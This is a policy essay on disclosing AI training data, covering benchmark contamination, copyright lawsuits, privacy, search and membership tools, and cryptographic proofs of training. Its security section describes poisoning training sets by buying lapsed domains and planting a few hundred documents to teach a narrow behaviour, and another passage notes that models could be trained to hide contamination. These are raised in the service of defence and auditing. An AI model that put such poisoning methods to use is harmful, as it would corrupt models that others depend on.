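People who want developers to publish more about their training data would use the information in different ways. An author may want to know whether a model was trained on her novel, while a researcher may want to know why it gives different answers in Chinese and English. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists copyright, data protection, non-discrimination, research and competition among the purposes of the summaries that EU law requires. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), written with a co-author from Mozilla, says that researchers could study how the data affects a model's behaviour. One document is unlikely to serve all these purposes well, because each needs different information.

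### Levels of access

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by researchers at Stanford University, sorts disclosure into levels according to what outsiders receive. The table applies these levels to the hobbyist's page about bicycle hubs.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What they could learn about the page |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | Sources, size and processing steps | The developer used Common Crawl and filtered it |
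| Description of the supply chain | Who collected, licensed and labelled the data, and on what terms | The developer had no licence for pages like this one |
| Membership access | A yes or no answer about a given document | The page is in the data |
| Subset access | A sample, or one part of the data | What similar pages look like |
| Full access | All of the data | How many copies of the page there are |

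Full access includes most of what the other levels offer, but it doesn't reveal the supply chain. Nobody could tell from the text alone whether the hobbyist had agreed to its use. The summaries that California and the EU require contain only descriptions, and according to the paper, no current policy requires membership access.

### Checking whether test questions were in the data

Developers advertise their models with scores on public tests, but a high score means little if the model has already trained on the questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers who publish scores should also publish the training data or report how much of the test it contained, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. The paper cites a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the website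 Codeforces, but none of the more recent ones it was given.

For nine of the 30 models examined in 2024, outsiders had enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four of these had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their own analysis.

Outsiders can also look for overlap between a test and a model's training data without seeing the data, but the methods are limited. One method checks whether the model predicts the test's questions better in their published order than in a shuffled order, as it should if it has memorised the file. This method may fail if the test appeared only a few times in training, and a developer could train a model to hide the signs of overlap. Test creators can keep their questions private, but then everyone has to trust one organisation's judgement that the test is valid.

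Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the Olmo 3 data and found at least 49.5 per cent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and tried to remove test questions from its data. It has since fixed the error. This is a very good argument for publication, because outsiders caught a mistake that the developer had missed. But the puzzles were in post-training data, so publishing only the pretraining data would not have exposed them.

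The researchers also looked for semantic duplicates, meaning training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They searched all of the post-training data but only 1 per cent of the earlier data. Even so, they found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the Codeforces problems. Standard methods for removing test questions caught few of these duplicates. The best method removed 6.5 per cent of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9 per cent of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP duplicates.

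Such duplicates can still raise scores. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned models on data in which about four items in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that the training data did not cover. In the team's experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, which suggests that the models had learned something specific to the test. The evidence is weaker for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test, which may have been too hard to show any improvement.

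*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* lists membership access as the minimum needed to check whether test questions are in the data. Membership access would have been enough to find the ZebraLogic puzzles, but a search for the same wording would miss most semantic duplicates, which are questions with the same meaning in different words. Finding those requires at least a sample of the data. A developer that searched only for matching text could honestly report almost no overlap even if the data contained many reworded test questions.

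### Protecting personal data and enforcing copyright

The arguments about personal data and copyright assume that people can find out whether a model trained on their text, and that the law then lets them do something about it.

A description rarely shows whether a particular text was used. It can show that the data includes social media posts, which may help a regulator decide whom to investigate, but a person who wants to know whether her own posts were used needs membership access. Testing the model is not a reliable substitute. A model may never reproduce a text it was trained on, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* cites research in which models reproduced passages that were not in their training data by combining fragments of other text.

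Even documentation that clearly shows a work was used in training may not help its copyright holder. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, argues that transparency only helps copyright holders enforce the rights they already have, which differ between countries. Japan and Singapore allow a broad range of copying for computational analysis, so a novelist might have no claim against a developer that copied her book there. Britain allows such copying without permission only for non-commercial purposes. The EU lets copyright holders opt out, and American courts must decide whether training counts as fair use. Matulionyte (2026), in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, counts over forty legal actions in the US alone.

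The EU summary is meant to help copyright holders enforce their opt-outs, but it does not name individual works. Buick adds that developers who rely on the text and data mining exception may keep their copies only for as long as the analysis requires, so evidence of what they used may no longer exist. The European Commission says the AI Office will not check whether particular works were in the data. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used content from a given website, but this is voluntary and does little for an author who does not know which website supplied a pirated copy of her novel.

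Some claimants can find out by suing. A court allowed authors who sued OpenAI to inspect its training data. Public disclosure matters more to people who cannot afford a lawsuit, or who need some evidence before they can start one.

### Choosing between products

Publishing detailed documentation could also let customers compare models and reward developers who use better data. This would work only if customers understood the disclosures and had real alternatives.

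Most people will not read a long account of data processing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* cites American home loans, where about 50 disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. The paper recommends designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else.

Outsiders who compare models by their training data may also find few differences. Open Future argues that the largest developers all pretrain on more or less the same text because they use everything public that they can get. If so, complete lists of the main websites they draw on would look almost identical. But developers filter and mix the same sources differently, and the EU template does not ask for the exact mix, so the summaries may make models look more alike than they are.

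Companies that build products on other developers' models are better placed to use the information. The Commission hopes they will assess how diverse the data is and correct for gaps. A Latvian bank choosing a model for a chatbot, for example, would learn more about the quality of the answers by testing each model in Latvian than by reading a summary. But if a summary showed that most of the Latvian text was machine-translated from English, the bank would know to test whether the model understands Latvian banking rules.

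### Lessons from food labels

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* identifies three gaps in laws on data transparency, using American nutrition labels as a comparison.

A specification gap occurs when the information a law requires does not match the law's purpose. Supporters of California's AB 2013 hoped it would help people make informed purchases and reduce bias. After opponents objected, legislators changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and let developers give ranges instead of figures. The remaining requirements were too general for either purpose.

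Disclosure rules have an enforcement gap when nobody makes sure that companies comply and report accurately. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of foods and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency still gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. These figures are old and the test covered only two vitamins, so they do not show that labels are useless. But food labels are much easier to check than descriptions of training data. Anyone can have a laboratory measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, whereas there is no reliable way to measure from a finished model how much of its training data was code.

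Disclosing training data can also cost a developer more than withholding it. California's AB 2013 would likely be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation and requires individuals who sue to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money. A developer that admits to using pirated books could face a far more costly copyright case.

An impact gap remains if companies publish accurate information but nobody behaves differently. When American food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little. Google was similarly cautious in its AB 2013 statement. It acknowledged that the datasets for services from Search to YouTube may include copyrighted material, so an individual author learns almost nothing from the statement.

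### Explaining and predicting behaviour

Open Future argues that outsiders need more than a list of sources to understand a model's behaviour, because filtering and anonymising text can change what the model writes. For example, a description of the filters for toxic text could help outsiders assess how a developer tries to prevent harmful output. The experiments on filtering support Open Future's argument, although they also show that a stricter filter does not always make a model safer.

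Outsiders who knew exactly what was in a dataset could still misjudge the model trained on it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. Later decisions can introduce a bias, as post-training seems to do with political leaning. A developer can also compensate for an unrepresentative dataset by giving some text more weight. If 1 per cent of a dataset is in a particular dialect and the developer trains on that part five times as often, the dialect makes up nearly 5 per cent of what the model learns from. Someone who inspected the dataset without knowing about this weighting would expect a different model.

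The table lists one effect from each main area of evidence, with the lowest level of access at which an outsider could have detected its cause.

| Cause | Lowest level of access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-scripted news in Chinese web text | Sample | Most copies are on ordinary websites, so a list of sources would miss them |
| A quality filter that favours writing from richer areas | Description, if exact enough to rebuild the filter | The final dataset does not contain the rejected pages |
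| A passage repeated 100 times | Full access | A 1 per cent sample would usually contain one copy or none |
| Removal of text about dangerous biology | Description, if it gives the method and the amount removed | Outsiders can then test what the model knows |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | Description, if it gives the purpose of each synthetic dataset | "Synthetic data" alone could mean rewritten web pages |
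| 250 planted documents | Full access, with some idea of what to look for | A 1 per cent sample would contain two or three of them |

A good description is enough for half of these, and for simpler facts such as the age of the text, the share of code and the amount of text in each language. Developers could publish such a description without releasing any data, but it would have to be much more precise than most current summaries. OpenAI's account of GPT-3's quality filter was that precise.

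For that filter, full access to the final dataset would have been less useful than a good description. Membership access might have helped, because an outsider could have submitted pages from Common Crawl and seen which kinds were missing. However, deduplication also removes pages, and the outsider could not have told which step had removed a given page.

Outsiders need only a random sample to estimate the share of any kind of document common enough to appear in it. State-scripted news made up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, so a random sample of 10,000 of those documents should contain about 164 state-scripted articles. If documents about well-behaved AIs made up 0.1 per cent of the data, a sample of that size would contain about ten. With membership access, outsiders could confirm that particular government articles were in the data, but not what share of the data such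 articles made up.

Samples of the training data often fail to reveal moderate repetition. A passage with 100 copies in the full data has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing more than once in a 1 per cent random sample. A publisher concerned about one book could instead use membership access, which lets outsiders check whether a particular text is in the data, if the results included the number of copies.

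Subliminal learning is an unusual case because a description of how the data was produced could reveal more than the data itself. Someone with full access to the data would see only lists of numbers. If the developer named the model that wrote them and disclosed the instructions it was given, an outsider would at least know that a model trained on the numbers might have picked up a preference from them.

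An outsider who found state-scripted news in a dataset would still need to train models in controlled experiments to measure how much it changed their answers. That requires data the researcher can alter and enough computing power to train on it. The main advantage of full access for research is that it allows such experiments. Descriptions of the data support only weaker studies, such as Liu and colleagues' comparison of 92 models.

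### What imperfect disclosure still allows

Open Future, which campaigned for the EU summaries, accepts that the summaries may not show people whether a developer trained a model on their data. It argues that they would still improve public understanding of how developers build these models. If the summaries showed that all the large models depend on the same public text, for example, governments might put less effort into copyright rules and more into sharing the value with those who produce that text.

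A poor summary also gives people something specific to complain about. AIAL could criticise developers for not naming the websites they crawled because the template asks for those names. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can report a developer that fails to publish a summary (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also launched a general complaint tool and another for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a summary is false could report it, which would partly make up for outsiders' inability to check it.

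There is less evidence that comparing summaries improves them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded five early summaries and asked four of the developers to discuss the results. When they wrote the paper, only the Apertus team had replied. It accepted the criticisms and said it would consider them in its next summary. However, AIAL gave the summary for Apertus 1.5 a B+ for transparency, down from an A for the original.

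The same three researchers argue in Tech Policy Press that if small teams can complete the template properly, well-funded companies can too. This is a good answer to complaints about the workload, but small open developers also have less to hide. Bria AI, for example, says it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires little detail about such data.

Complaints and grades can only enforce what the template requires. Open Future wanted developers to describe their filtering, sampling and labelling in enough detail for research on bias, but the AI Office required only general descriptions. A researcher therefore cannot learn from a summary whether a developer filtered its data to balance the representation of men and women. A good description could reveal three of the causes in the table, and for these a more demanding template would help more than strict enforcement of the present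 one. The Commission did not require more detail because it wanted to keep developers' exact curation methods confidential.

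## What are the reasons to withhold it, and can partial disclosure meet them?

Five common reasons for publishing little about training data are protecting confidential curation methods, the risk of lawsuits, security, privacy and cost. Privacy is mainly a reason to withhold the text itself, while a developer worried about lawsuits may not want to name any dataset.

### Trade secrets

A good recipe for pretraining data can take hundreds of experiments to find, but is easy to copy. For example, a model trained on the filtered dataset FineWeb-Edu needed about an eighth as much text to reach the same test score as one trained on the next-best dataset. A company that kept such a filter private would spend much less on computing than its rivals, and would lose that advantage if it described the filter precisely.

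Sources can be valuable for the same reason, as xAI argues in its case against California. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the company has employees sign confidentiality agreements and tells only approved people where it stores its datasets.

The judge who refused xAI's request still accepted that dataset details could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their California disclosures without going to court. But those disclosures are too vague to show whether a precise one would be harmless.

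Companies that publish precise recipes are better evidence that publishing is practical. Hugging Face explained how it made FineWeb, and Nvidia released the Nemotron datasets. But neither company depends mainly on selling access to a leading model, and Nvidia sells more chips when other companies train models. OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore have more to lose by publishing.

Some facts would help outsiders much more than rivals, such as the amount of text in each language, the releases of Common Crawl used and the purpose of each synthetic dataset. Quality filters are harder to disclose without helping rivals, because researchers need the same details to test a filter as competitors need to copy it. Developers could publish those details after a delay. Gururangan and colleagues published their study of GPT-3's filter two years after OpenAI described it, so old details can still support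 research, though they would be less useful to someone choosing a model today.

### Lawsuits over named datasets

Naming a dataset can get a developer sued. In *Hendrix v Apple*, filed in September 2025, two novelists sued the company over the training of its models, including the small research model OpenELM. In their complaint, Hendrix and Roberson (2025) traced their books through documents from three organisations. Apple's paper on OpenELM listed the "Books" part of the RedPajama dataset as training data. RedPajama's documentation described that part as a copy of Books3, and the paper introducing the Pile identified the file-sharing site Bibliotik as the source of Books3.

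IPWatchdog's *Authors Take Page from Anthropic in Alleging Apple Infringed Works* (2025) reports that a second suit, in October 2025, also relied on Apple's model card and code page. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Hit With AI Copyright Lawsuit Filed by 'Lady Emily' Author* reports a third. In its answer to the first group of authors, Apple (2026) admits that it trained OpenELM on RedPajama's books, but argues that this was fair use and stresses that OpenELM is not part of its commercial Apple Intelligence system.

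Apple disclosed less about the commercial models, naming only licensed data, public datasets and pages from its own crawler. Hendrix and Roberson argued that the public datasets probably also included Books3. Apple admits that the data for some of these models contained books or parts of books, but says it lacks the information to confirm or deny claims about particular datasets.

Two models from the software company Databricks show what a developer can gain by disclosing less. MosaicML, which Databricks bought in 2023, had published a table listing RedPajama's books in the training data for its model MPT-30B. Saveri Law Firm's *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, a page by lawyers for the authors suing Databricks, treats that table as an admission. The same team then built DBRX and did not identify its training data. When asked whether that data included copyrighted work,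 an executive said only that the team had used "open data sets that the community knows", according to *Discovery Statement re DBRX in In re Mosaic* (2025).

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the claim over DBRX in August 2025 because the authors had no facts about what Databricks had used to train it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer grants Mosaic ML's partial motion to dismiss copyright claims* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025) reports that the claims over MPT continued. Eight months later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026) allowed a rewritten claim over DBRX to go ahead. Breyer had earlier told the authors they could try again if discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, gave them the facts they lacked.

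The authors had access to discovery because they already had a claim over MPT. Secrecy about the other model delayed a further claim by eight months, and if MosaicML had published nothing about MPT either, they might never have brought it.

Meta's first Llama report named Books3, and book authors used that disclosure to sue the company in 2023, according to Skadden's *Court Grants Motion To Dismiss in Kadrey AI Training Data Case* (2023). The Llama 3.1 report did not name its sources. Meta may have had other reasons for the change, but the legal risk of naming sources was clear.

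The best reply is that the copying creates the legal risk, and disclosure only lets copyright holders find out about it. A developer can defend lawful copying in court, while secrecy about unlawful copying keeps copyright holders from enforcing their rights. Matulionyte adds that those who would rather sell a licence than sue also need to know who is using their work. But defending even a lawful use is expensive, so the most open developers may pay the most in legal costs. A law could reduce this incentive for secrecy by lowering damages for developers that name their sources, or by presuming that a developer used a work if it refuses to say whether it did.

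### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

The most expensive case so far also began with a disclosure. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, Bartz, Graeber and Johnson (2024) cited a research paper in which Anthropic described a dataset taken mostly from the Pile, and a spokesperson's confirmation that the company had used the Pile to train Claude. They argued that Claude had therefore been trained on Books3.

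The case then revealed much more about where Anthropic got its books. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic had downloaded at least five million pirated books from the website Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. The judge ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

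Anthropic settled a copyright class action for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works before fees. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval in July (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the settlement the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit and reports that several people have appealed.

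The settlement covers books from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, but not Books3, the collection that Anthropic's disclosures had pointed to. Anthropic therefore paid for downloads it had not made public, though the published dataset name helped the authors start the case.

For the authors, this is evidence that disclosure works, since a few public statements about one dataset led to payment for hundreds of thousands of books, but it also gives other developers a reason to make no such statements. Settling did not end Anthropic's legal exposure either. In May 2026, the publisher Cognella (2026) sued over the company's pirated downloads and scanned books, both of which the fair use order had described the year before.

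### Security

A list of sources can show an attacker where to plant text. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied image datasets that, like LAION-5B, consist of published links. Some links pointed to domains whose registration had lapsed. Anyone could buy those domains and put new images there, which would then reach people who downloaded the dataset later. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in one dataset. If planted text works similarly, an attacker may need only a few hundred documents to teach a language model a narrow behaviour.

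A list of removed documents could be dangerous too. If a developer filtered out papers relevant to biological weapons, publishing their titles would show other people which papers to read.

The link attack works because people download the files after the list comes out. Publishing a list cannot change a model that has already finished training. It might help someone attack the next model, but attackers can already guess that most developers will use Common Crawl. Developers can also publish a hash of each file so anyone who downloads the data later can detect changes.

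Secrecy also makes problems harder for outsiders to find, as Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) argue in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, using LAION-5B as an example. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold lists of hazardous documents and the web addresses a developer plans to crawl next, but a weaker reason to withhold an account of past training data or a description of a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to remove dangerous biology material.

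### Privacy

A web page may contain someone's phone number, medical history or old forum posts. If that person deletes the page, a published dataset still contains a copy that strangers can search by name. LAION found that a developer can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Publishing only a 1 per cent sample of the web documents behind Olmo 3 would still release more than 30 million documents, too many to check by hand.

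Privacy is a strong argument against releasing raw text from the web, but it gives developers little reason not to describe that text. A developer can report how it searched for personal information and how much it removed without revealing anyone's details. Withholding the data gives people only limited protection, since the model may repeat memorised details to users. People who do not know that a developer has their data are also unlikely to ask for its removal.

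### Cost

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2025) argued in *California's A.B. 412* that making developers identify the copyrighted works in their data was "an impossible standard" that could crush small companies and strengthen the largest ones.

Copyright exists as soon as someone writes a text, so no register lists every protected work. A single web page can contain an article, a photograph and readers' comments, all with different owners. Even the owners of registered books take work to trace. To find the owners of the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement, the administrator used information from more than 170 publishers, authors' groups, the US Copyright Office and commercial sources such as Amazon.

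The administrator expected its expenses to reach about $15 million, or $31 per work. That includes notifying owners and processing claims, so identifying the works cost less. But even at one cent per document, checking the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix would cost more than $31 million. A large company could pay that, but a start-up or a university probably could not.

However, a developer can report which texts it used without deciding who owns them. A crawler normally records the address of every page it saves. When Anthropic downloaded pirated books, it also downloaded catalogues of their titles, authors and ISBNs. Describing sources also costs much less than checking copyright, and small teams wrote some of the best summaries under the EU's rules. Cost is a good argument against making developers determine the copyright status of everything they use, but not against asking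 them to keep the records they already have.

### Source lists with size bands

A developer could name its sources but give their sizes only as ranges, which California and the EU already accept for some figures.

Readers could learn more from narrower bands for each kind of text, without seeing the exact recipe. Suppose the bands were 0 to 5 per cent, 5 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 40 and over 40. Readers could then check whether code made up more than 20 per cent of the data, since Liu and colleagues found worse results on language tasks above roughly that level. Competitors still could not tell whether the share was 11 or 19 per cent. Languages would need finer bands at the bottom, because 0.01 per cent and 4 per cent would otherwise fall in the same band.

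This would cost developers little, but it would not describe their filters. Outsiders would also have to trust the figures.

### Search tools

A developer could keep its corpus private but let people search it with a tool like OLMoTrace. The tool could show only a short extract from each matching document, or just the number of matches.

Counts alone could still be informative. Waight and colleagues could have used them to find much of the state-scripted news, and a publisher could see how often a passage from a book appears in the pretraining data.

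A search tool that relied on exact matching would miss reworded text. If it showed extracts, it would need limits, since someone could otherwise copy a whole book by searching for the end of each extract in turn. The developer could also leave sensitive sources out of the index, and outsiders would have no easy way to tell.

### Membership queries

Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, built a tool that checks whether a dataset contains a given string. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which strings are in the dataset. To build the filter, software runs each string through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in a long row of bits, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new string, the software runs it through the same hash functions and reads the bits at the positions they pick. If any of those bits is 0, the string was definitely not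 in the data.

If they are all 1, the string was probably there, but other strings may have set the same bits. With n strings, m bits and k hash functions, the chance of such a false match is about:

false match rate = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With ten bits per string and seven hash functions, 0.8 per cent of strings that are not in the dataset will match by chance. A long passage contains many strings, so they are very unlikely to all match by chance. Marone and Van Durme's record is about 3 per cent of the size of the dataset and contains no readable text.

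BigCode, an open research project, lets programmers check whether its code dataset, The Stack, contains their work and ask for its removal. Courts can order companies to disclose whether particular works are in their private data. According to Justia's *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC*, the judge let lawyers for the authors suing Anthropic question the company under oath about whether its training set included their clients' books.

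The answer to a query depends on what counts as training data. Anthropic kept millions of books in its library but trained each model on only some of them, so a book on the settlement list may not have been used to train a particular model. Databricks argued that the authors had alleged copying only during DBRX's development, not in its final training data. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a book was not in the final data even if it had used the book in earlier experiments. Queries would be more useful if they covered the raw collection, the filtered data and the final mix separately. They could then also show whether filtering had removed a page.

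Queries can also reveal private information. Someone could submit "Jane Smith of 4 Elm Road has diabetes" and learn from a match that the sentence was in the data. A developer that runs the query service can require longer passages and limit the number of queries. It cannot enforce these rules once it has published a Bloom filter, because anyone can then test guesses on their own computer.

### Confidential access

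Confidential access lets a court, regulator or independent auditor examine the data without making it public. American courts already do this under protective orders, which restrict who can see evidence and how they can use it.

Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI had given the plaintiffs two datasets that allegedly contained pirated books, but resisted handing over all of another dataset used for GPT-4. It offered only documents of at least 20,000 words, which would include most novels but miss short stories and extracts. The plaintiffs said this would not let them find every infringement. Anthropic gave the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind several models, then took it back two months before the fair use ruling.

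The public may also learn very little from such access. The published version of the 2026 order on DBRX shows that the judge found the allegations sufficient, but it omits the main facts about what Databricks allegedly copied.

An auditor interested in behaviour could publish totals without revealing any text, such as how much state-scripted news the data contains or how much of each group's writing a filter removes. This would answer most concerns about trade secrets and privacy. The auditor would need access to the rejected pages as well as the final dataset, and permission to publish results that the developer dislikes. That permission is harder to guarantee if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

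Certification, in which an outside body checks that a dataset meets a standard, raises similar problems. Matulionyte examined publishing datasets, publishing summaries and certification, and found that each suits some datasets but not others. A collection of licensed books and a crawl of billions of web pages would probably need different rules.

### Cryptographic proofs

All of these methods require some trust that the developer has shown the right data. As an easy safeguard, the developer can publish a commitment, a short number calculated from the whole dataset, when it releases the model. In a common method called a Merkle tree, software hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs until only one number remains. If the developer later gives an auditor an altered dataset, its number won't match the published one.

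The developer can also use the tree to prove that it included one document without revealing the others. It supplies one hash for each level of the tree, which is enough to recalculate the final number from that document. For 3.15 billion documents, this takes only 32 hashes.

A commitment to a dataset does not prove that the developer trained the model on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The developer also commits in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data, which makes it harder to invent a convincing record afterwards.

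The verifier can repeat the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compare the results. A model also temporarily predicts text better just after training on it, so if a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the documents the developer says it was just trained on, the record is probably false. These methods detected a wide range of attempts to cheat.

Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier has to choose which segments to repeat. If a developer falsified one of 100 segments and the verifier repeated five at random, the verifier would have a 5 per cent chance of picking the false one. Results also differ slightly between computers, so the verifier must allow small differences. The effect of a few hundred planted documents might be small enough to fall within that margin.

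This method still depends on confidential access, because the verifier sees the data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that by letting a developer prove that it trained a model on a committed dataset without revealing the model or the data. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. It took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, with only 16 examples per step. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and use far more data in each step, so they would need a much faster method.
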